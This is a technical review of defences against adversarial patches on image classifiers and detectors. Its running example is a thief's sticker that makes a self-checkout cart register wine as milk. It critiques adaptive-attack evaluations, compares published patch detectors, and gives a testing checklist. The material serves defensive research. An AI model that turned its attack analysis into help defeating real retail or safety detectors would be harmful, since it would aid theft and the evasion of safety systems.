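|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 80% | 98% | 89% | 92% | 88% |
| Detector and extraction check | 99% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Detector and scene-processing check | 89% | 100% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Detector and both checks | 53% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

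The last four columns give the share of successful patches that raised an alarm. Each configuration still caught at least 90% of the patches aimed at it. The paper's text gives the minimum as 92%, but 90% appears three times in the table. Either the text is wrong, or it refers only to the summed-probability rule, whose lowest figure is 92%.

Hofman and colleagues take the search's failure to converge as a sign that the defence is strong. They explain that a patch covers only part of the bottle, and the uncovered part shares few keypoints with a milk carton. In the scene-processing check, they say, the blur and noise change the scene so much that the search can't find a pattern that survives them.

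They deliberately left the extraction model out of the attack. They argue that if a patch made the model cut out the wrong part of the scene, the cut-out would not contain the patch and would look little like milk. The check would then classify it as something other than milk, and the alarm would still go off.

### What the failed searches leave open

The explanation about keypoints is plausible. As long as most of the wine label is visible, its keypoints still match the stored pictures of wine, and a small sticker has to outnumber them. But a failed search can also mean that the search was unsuitable, and match counts are a poor guide for a gradient. If the program uses Lowe's ratio test, the number of matches with prototype $i$ is

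$$n_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{d_1(j)}{d_2(j)} \le 0.8\right]$$

where $j$ runs over the keypoints of the cut-out and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a change to the patch lowers one keypoint's ratio from 0.95 to 0.81. That is real progress towards a match, but $n_i$ stays the same. The gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere, so a search that relies on it gets no guidance, whether or not a successful patch exists.

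The adaptive results suggest a weak attack. Every detection rate in the table is at least as high as the corresponding rate for ordinary patches, and most are higher. The extraction check caught 98% of the ordinary patches and 100% of those designed to evade it. Hofman and colleagues had expected adaptive patches to fool the detector less often but escape the alarm more easily.

Multiplying the success rate against the detector by the share of missed patches gives the overall success rate. Under the two-stage rule, about 9.6% of ordinary white-box attempts succeed, compared with $53\% \times 10\% = 5.3\%$ of those aimed at both checks. Under the summed-probability rule, the figures are 6.4% and 2.7%. A thief who knows about the defence can still use an ordinary patch, so the lower figures understate what such a thief could achieve.

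The relaxed settings are another reason for doubt. Hofman and colleagues seem to have relaxed only the attack's copy of the defence, though they write as if this gave the attacker an advantage. The false positive rates on clean videos were the same as in the white-box test, which would be a strange coincidence if the cart's own checks had been relaxed. The attack used a blur strength of 1, whereas the cart normally uses 12. So the attack probably optimised the patches against a much weaker defence than the one they were tested on.

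The reasoning about the extraction model covers only bad cut-outs that leave out the patch. The model could instead keep the patch and leave out part of the real label, which would remove evidence for wine. It could also return no cut-out, and the result would then depend on how the program handles a missing cut-out. Existing patches can damage the output of segmentation models, so a tester would need to measure these cases.

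The attack on both checks is also harder than necessary against the two-stage rule, because an attacker only needs to defeat the scene-processing check. The summed-probability rule does require an attacker to deal with both checks at once. The 53% success rate against the detector may be because this is difficult, or because the parts of the attack were poorly balanced.

### Nearest neighbours and feature matching under attack

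Deep k-Nearest Neighbours shows how much a defence's test results can depend on the strength of the attack. Papernot and McDaniel tested their method with an adaptive attack that mostly failed. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) repeated that attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then tried one of their own. A nearest-neighbour vote presents an attacker with the same difficulty as a match count, since a stored example either gets a vote or doesn't. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack replaced this abrupt change with a gradual one during the search.

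The defence was right on 98.8% of clean digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the older attack lowered accuracy to 88.9% and the new one lowered it to 17.4%.

Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that no threshold on the credibility score would catch their attacks without also rejecting many clean images. The score averaged 0.66 on clean digits and 0.10 on these attacked ones. With a different limit on the changes, attacked digits averaged 0.38, closer to the clean average, while accuracy was under 1%.

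For a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 1$, an exact method can find the smallest change that causes an error. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, compared this method with two faster attacks. The exact method took about 30 hours, and their own attack turned out to be far from the best possible.

| Attack | Average size of the change | Running time |
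|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 2.48 | 30 hours |
| Their 2019 attack | 3.43 | 1 minute |
| Their 2020 attack | 2.75 | 5 minutes |

A tester who used the 2019 attack would have overestimated the necessary change by 39%, and one who used the 2020 attack by 11%. The improved attack also worked on three defences that apply nearest neighbours to a network's internal features. All three could look robust under a weaker attack, but none was more robust than a network trained on attacked images.

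These experiments show that a nearest-neighbour vote doesn't by itself protect a classifier, and that an attack on such a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. They don't show that a patch can defeat X-Detect's classifier, which counts local matches, because they changed whole pictures of digits and tested classifiers that compared pixels or network features.

There is less research on feature matching. One argument for SIFT is that its descriptors are less sensitive to slight perturbations than raw pixels are, and *SIFT-Graph* (2025) builds a defence on SIFT keypoints for this reason. The argument doesn't cover patches, which aren't limited to slight changes.

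*A survey on Kornia* (2020), which describes a software library for computer vision, demonstrates that gradients can work on feature matching. The demonstration altered two pictures that didn't match until many of their SIFT descriptors did, and the false matches survived a geometric check of the kind that Lowe recommends. It altered whole pictures, which gives an attacker far more freedom than a sticker does, and it used a different method to find the keypoints. Still, it shows that using SIFT doesn't guarantee that searches like those against X-Detect will fail.

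Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, added two patches to photographs of the same scene from different viewpoints, so that keypoints on one patch would match the other. They designed the patches for SuperPoint, a neural network that finds and describes keypoints, and then tried them on SIFT. With their best patch, the rate of false matches between the patches was 75% for SIFT and 83% for SuperPoint.

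The patch harmed the final result much less with SIFT than with SuperPoint. Pao and colleagues used the matches to work out how the camera had moved, and counted how often the estimate was accurate to within a small tolerance. The share of accurate estimates fell from 51% to 33% with SuperPoint, but only from 59% to 55% with SIFT. One likely reason is that just 2% of SIFT's keypoints lay on the patch, compared with 20% of SuperPoint's. The program also discarded matches that were geometrically inconsistent with each other.

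X-Detect has less protection because its formula contains no geometric check and because extraction removes the background, so a patch's keypoints make up a larger share of the total. These results therefore strengthen the case for adding a geometric check, but they don't predict how often a patch designed for SIFT would succeed against a bottle extracted from its background.

### Adaptive attacks in the 2025 benchmark

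Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of patch defences includes adaptive attacks, though not on X-Detect. These attacks easily bypassed SAC, one of the two older defences in the cart test. They had little effect on PAD, which looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its use of Segment Anything, a complex model that makes gradient-based optimisation hard, and to its reliance on differences in meaning between a patch and the scene. They attribute the relative robustness of DIFFender, a defence built on an image generator, to the generator's randomness. Athalye and colleagues would treat both hard-to-use gradients and randomness as reasons to try a different attack before trusting the result.

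The tests were also unequal. For five defences, including SAC and DIFFender, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers. For Ad-YOLO and one other, they traced the gradient through the defence. They couldn't do this for PAD, so they instead required the patch to resemble its surroundings. PAD therefore withstood a less direct attack than some of its competitors faced. Other researchers have run gradient-based attacks on Segment Anything, so PAD's use of that model shouldn't by itself prevent a direct test.

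Zheng and colleagues' explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for unusually high entropy in the picture. They argue that a patch that suppresses these properties also loses much of its effect on the detector. If so, the attacker faces a trade-off that a better search method wouldn't remove. Hofman and colleagues' explanation for the extraction check may involve a similar trade-off. A small patch leaves the wine label visible as evidence for wine, while one large enough to hide the label is easier for staff to notice. A test could measure this trade-off by varying the size of the patch.

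### A checklist for an extract-and-classify defence

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically, because a useless defence can pass every item. The tests below adapt their advice to a system that cuts out an object and compares it with stored pictures.

1. Write down the attacker's goal and limits before starting, for example to make any expensive product register as any cheaper one, with a sticker that covers at most 15% of its visible surface. Give the attacker the code, the prototypes and the alarm settings.
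2. Attack the detector with the alarm switched off, then add one check at a time. If the attack fails before any check is running, the attack needs fixing. Hold random noise at a fixed value at first, and restore the randomness once the attack works.
3. Keep the attack's copy of the defence identical to the real one. If the search fails at full blur, reduce the blur in both, then raise it step by step and record where the attack stops working.
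4. Include the extraction model in the attack. Count bad outlines, missing cut-outs and abstentions separately, and state what the alarm does in each case.
5. Don't rely on the gradient of a match count or a vote. Test with a smooth approximation, and also with a search that uses only the system's outputs.
6. Double the number of search steps and check that the success rate no longer rises. Repeat the search from several starting points.
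7. Increase the permitted size of the patch until it covers the whole product. The success rate should rise to 100%, because at that size the patch can simply be a picture of a milk carton.
8. Test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting known weaknesses in a defence and checking whether the attack finds them. This matters because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points out, adaptive attacks can contain bugs of their own.
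9. Combine the results of all attacks for each scene, including the ordinary patches. If one attack gets 5 of 100 products past the alarm and another gets 6 different ones past it, the attacker's success rate is 11%.
10. Report the share of attempted thefts that succeed, at a false positive rate that the shop can afford. A curve of one rate against the other shows what a stricter or more lenient alarm would change.
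11. Print the best patches and repeat the test with products moving into a real cart. Then publish the code and the trained models, so that people with no stake in the defence can try to defeat it.

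## Looking for the patch instead of checking the object

X-Detect compares products with stored pictures of products, and its extraction check uses no description of a patch. Most other defences search the image for a patch, regardless of which object it sits on.

Unlike an extraction check, a patch search doesn't need a catalogue of everything the camera may see, which a shop has but a self-driving car doesn't. Since a patch search compares no labels, it can in principle find a patch that hides an object as easily as one that relabels it. But it works only if a new patch resembles patches the defender has already collected or departs from the usual statistics of images. The attacker designs the pattern and so has some control over both. The best argument for storing objects is that a thief has no control over what the wine looks like in the store's prototypes.

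### How five patch finders work

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard are trained on examples of patches. SAC outlines patches with a segmentation network, and Ad-YOLO treats them as an extra class of object, as in the cart test. NAPGuard is a separate detector that only draws boxes around patches, as Zheng and colleagues describe in the supplement to their benchmark. It is designed for naturalistic patches, such as those that look like dogs or flowers. Its training emphasises features typical of aggressive patches, and in use it suppresses natural-looking features.

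PAD and NutNet don't train on patches. PAD uses Segment Anything to divide the picture into segments, then looks for areas whose content is unrelated to the surroundings and whose pixels differ statistically from those nearby. NutNet cuts the picture into blocks and passes each block $b$ through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it as $R(b)$. A large error $\|b - R(b)\|$ marks the block as suspicious. Since an ordinary autoencoder may rebuild a patch quite well too, NutNet trains its own to rebuild clean images well and everything else badly. *ODDR* describes a related method, which treats a patch as a statistical outlier among the features of its own image.

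Groceries are difficult for all of these methods. PAD could easily mark a yellow discount sticker as a patch, because the sticker is unrelated to the wine behind it. Jing and colleagues designed SATED to avoid such mistakes. NutNet may fail to rebuild a label unlike anything in its training pictures. A store could retrain NutNet on clean pictures of its own products, but the store would then need a catalogue after all.

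### Retrieving known patches from a database

*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that, like X-Detect's matching step, compares parts of the picture with stored examples, but the examples are patches instead of objects. The developers first prepare the database of patches.

1. They collect patches made by several attack methods and paste them at random places and sizes onto ordinary pictures.
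2. They divide each patched picture into a 5 × 5 grid. CLIP computes an embedding for the patch and for every cell that overlaps it, and the program stores these. The finished database has 3,500 patch–image pairs.

The program then checks a new picture as follows.

3. It divides the picture into a grid and computes an embedding $E_i$ for each cell.
4. It finds the most similar stored embedding for each cell, using cosine similarity:

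$$S_i = \max_{d} \frac{E_i \cdot E_d}{\|E_i\|\,\|E_d\|}$$

5. It keeps the cells with $S_i \ge 0.77$ and retrieves the closest stored patches and attacked pictures.
6. It puts these examples into a prompt together with the new picture, and a vision-language model answers whether the picture contains an adversarial patch.

Adding a new patch requires no training, so a store could add a thief's sticker to the database the day staff find it.

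Kazoom and colleagues tested four models on 400 pictures from ImageNet-Patch, a collection of everyday photographs with patches added by computer.

| Vision-language model | Accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 98% | 2.25 s |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO (open weights) | 95% | 2.17 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open weights) | 91% | 2.09 s |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 79% | 1.97 s |

Similarity alone isn't enough to detect patches reliably. A baseline that flagged pictures by retrieval, without a language model, was right 55% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The language model alone did no better, reaching 58% with a plain instruction and no examples. With four retrieved examples, Gemini 2.0 reached 91% to 99%, depending on the size of the patch and the classifier under attack.

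But the database may matter less than it seems from these figures. Another prompt told the model to look for irregular regions before deciding, and it reached 91.25%. As printed, that prompt contains no examples. If it was run that way, most of the improvement came from better instructions, and the database added about seven points. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and a stronger one might need no database.

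The distance measure also made a surprising difference, with accuracy falling to 89.75% when the program used straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. The two measures rank neighbours identically for embeddings of length 1, because $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so the gap must come from embeddings of unequal length or from a less well-chosen threshold.

#### Clean pictures

An accuracy of 98% on 200 clean and 200 attacked pictures means eight errors. If all eight were false alarms, the false positive rate was 4%. If none were, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms a day in the earlier example of a chain that sells 100,000 items. The other test used 873 photographs from APRICOT, all of which show a patch, so a program that always answered "attacked" would score 100%.

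The ImageNet-Patch results are also hard to reconcile with a half-clean test. The classifier ResNet-50 scores 97.5% on clean pictures but only 7.5% in the undefended row. If half the test pictures were clean, it would score at least about 49%, so that row seems to count only attacked pictures. If the rows for the defence do the same, they don't measure false alarms. However, Kazoom and colleagues describe a near-perfect separation of clean and attacked pictures with Gemini 2.0 and four examples, which suggests that false alarms were rare.

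How clean pictures pass the test is a concern for shops. The database holds no clean examples, so an ordinary picture should retrieve nothing, leaving the model with only the bare instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the bare instruction leads the model to miss a real patch. A model that tends to answer "no" will rarely flag a clean picture, as long as nothing in the database resembles it. But a garish cereal box might retrieve several patches, which the prompt would then include as evidence of an attack. Storing clean labels alongside the patches would be a sensible precaution.

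#### A threshold described backwards

Kazoom and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.77 as the best balance between missed patches and false alarms. They say thresholds approaching 1.0 are too permissive, because nearly every picture then retrieves similar ones. But their algorithm becomes stricter as the threshold rises, because it keeps only cells whose similarity is at or above it. Cells with similarities of 0.62, 0.79 and 0.91 give two candidates at 0.77 and none at 0.95. Their explanation would make sense for a limit on cosine distance, $1 - S_i$, where a higher limit admits more cells. Anyone who reuses 0.77 should check which quantity the code compares, since a distance limit of 0.77 would admit every cell with a similarity of at least 0.23.

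At 2.25 seconds per item, checking 100,000 items a day would take about 62 hours of processing, so this method, like APEX, suits a later check better than a first one. It would still need to be tested against a patch designed to stay under the similarity threshold, because the published experiments don't include that test.

### Learning the parts that patches share

A database works best when it contains something similar to the new patch. *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* presents AdvPatchXAI, which is meant to learn smaller features that many patches share. The paper calls these features prototypes. Each one is a neural network output that responds to some visual detail, rather than a stored picture like those in X-Detect.

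The baseline for AdvPatchXAI is PIP-Net, an earlier classifier of the same type. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains how PIP-Net gets from prototypes to an answer. At every location in the image, the network computes how well each of $K$ prototypes matches, and it normalises the responses so that the prototypes compete with each other. For each prototype, it keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the image, $s_k(x)$. A linear layer then adds up the evidence for each class $c$:

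$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{c,k}\, s_k(x), \qquad w_{c,k} \ge 0$$

In AdvPatchXAI, the classes are "clean" and "patched". Suppose a prototype for jagged colour edges matches one spot at 0.9 and has a weight of 5 for "patched". It adds 4.5 to the "patched" score, and the program can show the user where the match occurred. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can only support a class. The layer is sparse, meaning most prototypes end up with no influence. With a ResNet-50 backbone, training started with 2,048 prototypes and left 182 to 263 in use.

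PIP-Net learns its prototypes without anyone labeling them. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), it makes two altered views of each picture, and an alignment loss rewards the network for matching the same region to the same prototype in both. With that loss alone, one prototype could match everything, so another loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each training batch. Training uses class labels only in a later stage.

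AdvPatchXAI adds a patch decorrelation loss, where "patch" seems to mean a region of the picture and not an adversarial patch. It discourages features that carry the same information. A typical loss of this kind calculates the correlation $C_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ over a batch of pictures, and penalises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

If two features always rise and fall together, their term is 1, and training reduces that term. A detector with many distinct features is more likely to recognise some of them in an unfamiliar patch.

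#### Results on unseen patches

In a demanding test reported in *Supplementary Material for A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector*, Kumar and Agarwal trained the system on clean COCO pictures and pictures with one of ten patches, then tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for each patch and with four backbones, the networks that supply the features. The averages below are over the ten training patches.

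| Backbone | Average accuracy | Worst training patch | Best training patch | Average with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 79.7% | 99.3% | 84.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 89.6% | 67.3% | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| MobileNet | 88.7% | 64.9% | 98.6% | 68.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.0% | 75.9% | 96.3% | 74.9% |

The choice of training patch matters far more than the choice of network. The four networks' averages are within about four points of each other, but changing the patch changes the result by 20 to 34 points. A real defender would train on all ten patches, which would probably work better, though a new attacker's patch might still resemble none of them.

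AdvPatchXAI beat PIP-Net by 6.9 points with MobileNet and 4.73 with ResNet-50, but only by 0.28 with the Vision Transformer. The transformer's AUC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, looks wrong at 66.95%. On a test with equal numbers of clean and patched pictures, the AUC can't be lower than twice the accuracy minus 100%, which here is 79%. The lower figure may come from a single poor training patch.

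The visual explanations also deserve some caution. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate networks of this type so that their prototypes misrepresent how the network reached its decision. People tend to accept these explanations because the matching regions look convincing, much as participants accepted wrong answers when they saw neat keypoint matches.

#### Near-perfect until the patch changes

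*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tests simpler detectors on what appear to be the same ten patches. A standard network turned each picture into a list of features, and a traditional classifier used that list to label the picture as clean or patched.

When training and testing used the same patch, the older network VGG16 combined with AdaBoost, a classifier that adds up many simple rules, classified 99.3% of COCO pictures correctly. On new patches, the best combination was a Vision Transformer with a simple linear classifier, which averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO pictures and 76.9% on ImageNet pictures. AdaBoost and random forests, the two best classifiers on familiar patches, lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Adding noise to the pictures lowered the best combination's accuracy by another five or six points.

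If the detector is right about nearly all clean pictures, an accuracy of 80% means it misses about 40% of the new patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can create "a false sense of security". Ad-YOLO's detection rate fell even more steeply in the cart test.

AdvPatchXAI reaches 89.6% with the same kind of backbone, about ten points better than the linear classifier, so learning separate parts seems to help. However, it still depends on the training patches.

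### Eleven defences on the same pictures

The broadest comparison of patch defences is the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues presented at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, in October 2025. It covers 11 defences, 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The attacks produced 94 patches, and each appears in 1,000 pictures. The benchmark doesn't include X-Detect, and its main tests use patches that hide people from detectors.

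The table gives the average precision for detecting people. "Lowest" is the worst result across all combinations of attack and detector. Without a defence, the score on clean pictures is 92.70.

| Defence | Mean under attack | Lowest | Clean pictures | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
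| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
| LGS (looks for abrupt changes between pixels) | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard have nearly the same mean score, and their order changes from one detector to the next. On Faster R-CNN, for example, NAPGuard scores 85.81, NutNet 83.95 and PAD 80.14. NutNet's advantage is that it does not score very badly in any case. Zheng and colleagues compared DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker separately, because these two come with proofs that hold only for patches of limited size and number. Against a single patch on YOLOv3, they scored about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet.

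For a shop, the score on clean pictures matters more than the mean score under attack. NutNet scores 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard on attacked pictures but 3.27 lower on clean ones. By a rough weighted average, NutNet would be the better choice only if at least about 85% of pictures contained a patch. The tests on YOLOv7 show that unnecessary masking can do harm. The patches had a weak effect on this detector, which still scored 65.14 without a defence but only 63.66 with NutNet.

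The timings depend heavily on the set-up. *AntiStyler* (2026) reports totals of 45 ms for NutNet, 78 ms for SAC, 385 ms for NAPGuard and 55 seconds for PAD, each including 43 ms for Faster R-CNN. NutNet was faster than SAC in that test but slower in the benchmark. Kazoom and colleagues measured 1.58 seconds for SAC. PAD is much too slow for live video in both the benchmark and the *AntiStyler* timings.

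PAD also did worse with printed patches. Zheng and colleagues filmed 30 kinds of patch from three to nine metres away, and several defences that had done worse than PAD on digital pictures did better than it here. PAD usually found the patch, but it often masked the person too.

#### Why locating the patch accurately isn't enough

Some developers judge a defence by how closely its mask overlaps the real patch. In the benchmark, NAPGuard did best by this measure and NutNet was average, yet attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. With patches designed as repeating textures, NutNet's masks raised the detection score by 36 points with a 44% overlap, while NAPGuard's raised it by 24 points with a 49% overlap.

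Suppose, for example, that a patch covers 3,600 pixels. One mask covers only half of the patch, so the overlap is 1,800/3,600 = 50%. Another covers the whole patch and 5,400 pixels of wall, so the overlap is 3,600/9,000 = 40%. The detector will probably do better with the second mask, because half a patch may still fool it and erasing the wall does no harm. If the extra 5,400 pixels cover the person instead of the wall, the overlap is still 40%, but the detector misses the person.

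The method of averaging overlap can also mislead. Suppose a defence masks a patch of 10,000 pixels perfectly and misses one of 1,000 pixels in another picture. The average overlap per picture is 50%, but the overlap across all pixels is 91%. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds the attacked object. That is the right measure for repair. With either measure, testing an alarm in a shop still requires counting alarms on clean products.

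#### Why naturalistic patches are hard

Most defences barely improved the score when the patch looked like a dog, partly because these patches do less damage in the first place. With no defence, the score was still 73.48 for a dog patch made by the method GNAP, compared with 33.89 for the older AdvPatch. The table therefore estimates the share of the damage that each defence repairs, which is a fairer measure than the raw gain. It counts a return to the average clean score of 92.70 as a full recovery.

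| Defence | AdvPatch | GNAP (dog) | DM-NAP (Pomeranian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 31% | 0% | 1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 69% | 40% | 13% |
| NutNet | 65% | 37% | 47% |
| PAD | 59% | 50% | 62% |

The three defences that learned from examples of patches do much worse on the dogs. PAD, which has no such training, does about as well as before.

This pattern fits the explanation Zheng and colleagues propose, that naturalistic patches escape because they differ from the patches used to train defences. They compared collections of patches using a score based on the features a neural network extracts. Ordinary patches are close to each other by this score, while naturalistic ones are far from the rest, so training on ordinary patches gives a defence no examples similar to a patch that looks like a Pomeranian. One set of ordinary-looking patches was also far from the others, and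 it evaded NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO as well. Zheng's group found little difference between the frequencies of the two kinds of patch, although earlier researchers had thought that naturalistic patches escape because their fine detail, or high frequencies, blends in with the scene.

More varied training helps, as it should if unfamiliarity is the problem. Zheng's group retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their new collection. The average improvement was 15.09 points, but much of that came from SAC, whose score on a patch meant for clothing rose from 4.17 to 71.29 even though that patch was not in the training set. The median improvement was about eight points. Ad-YOLO improved by only four points on the same clothing patch. Retraining on the much smaller APRICOT collection instead lowered NAPGuard's score from 52.21 to 43.85.

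These results make it more plausible that Ad-YOLO and SAC failed in the cart because their training patches were too uniform. A store that wanted to use either would need a large and varied collection of patches on groceries, and nobody has published one.

### From pedestrians to groceries

The benchmark doesn't test relabelling, but it includes patches that make a detector report a person who isn't there. PAD and NutNet stopped these completely on all six detectors tested, and NAPGuard nearly did. SAC only halved the score of the false detections on YOLOv2, and Ad-YOLO had almost no effect. Zheng and colleagues conclude that whether a defence works doesn't depend mainly on the attacker's goal. This is reasonable for a method that removes the whole patch, because the patch's effect should disappear with it. But removing a relabelling patch from a bottle leaves a hole in the label, and the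 detector then has to recognise the wine from what remains.

*AntiStyler* reports a more direct test, on the Superstore pictures from the shopping cart. Its defence alters the picture to make its textures less like random noise, then masks the pixels that change most, which tend to belong to patches. Every defence in the comparison lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy on clean products. On patched products, AntiStyler improved accuracy and the others had no effect.

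The comparison wasn't quite even, because AntiStyler's settings were tuned on Superstore pictures, while the other defences ran with their published code and weights. Still, SAC did badly in the cart test even after extra training. A patch finder's good score on pedestrians is therefore weak evidence that it will work on groceries.

The two approaches also lead to different responses. An extraction check raises an alarm and can suggest the right product, but it doesn't give the detector a repaired picture. Most patch finders erase what they find so that the detector can continue, which suits a car that can't wait for a person to check. *Saliuitl* (2025) combines the two by first deciding whether there is an attack and repairing the picture only if there is. In the benchmark, black filling worked better than grey, and elaborate inpainting helped only some defences. APEX and SATED might therefore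 save time by using a black mask instead of inpainting.

| Case | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known catalogue, as in a shop | Extraction check | The store can photograph every product, and patch finders have done poorly on groceries. |
| Open catalogue, as on a street | Patch search, such as NutNet or NAPGuard | Nobody can store prototypes of everything a street camera may see. |
| Relabelling | Extraction check if there is a catalogue, otherwise a patch search | The check compares the labels that the attack changes. A patch search needs its own test on relabelling first. |
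| Hiding | Patch search, or a defence like DetectorGuard | The detector reports no label to compare. |
| Alarm for a person to review | Extraction check if there is a catalogue, otherwise AdvPatchXAI or patch retrieval | The check can show staff which product it recognised. The others can only point to a suspicious region or similar patches. |
| Automatic repair | Patch search that erases what it finds | The detector needs a cleaned picture, which an extraction check doesn't produce. |
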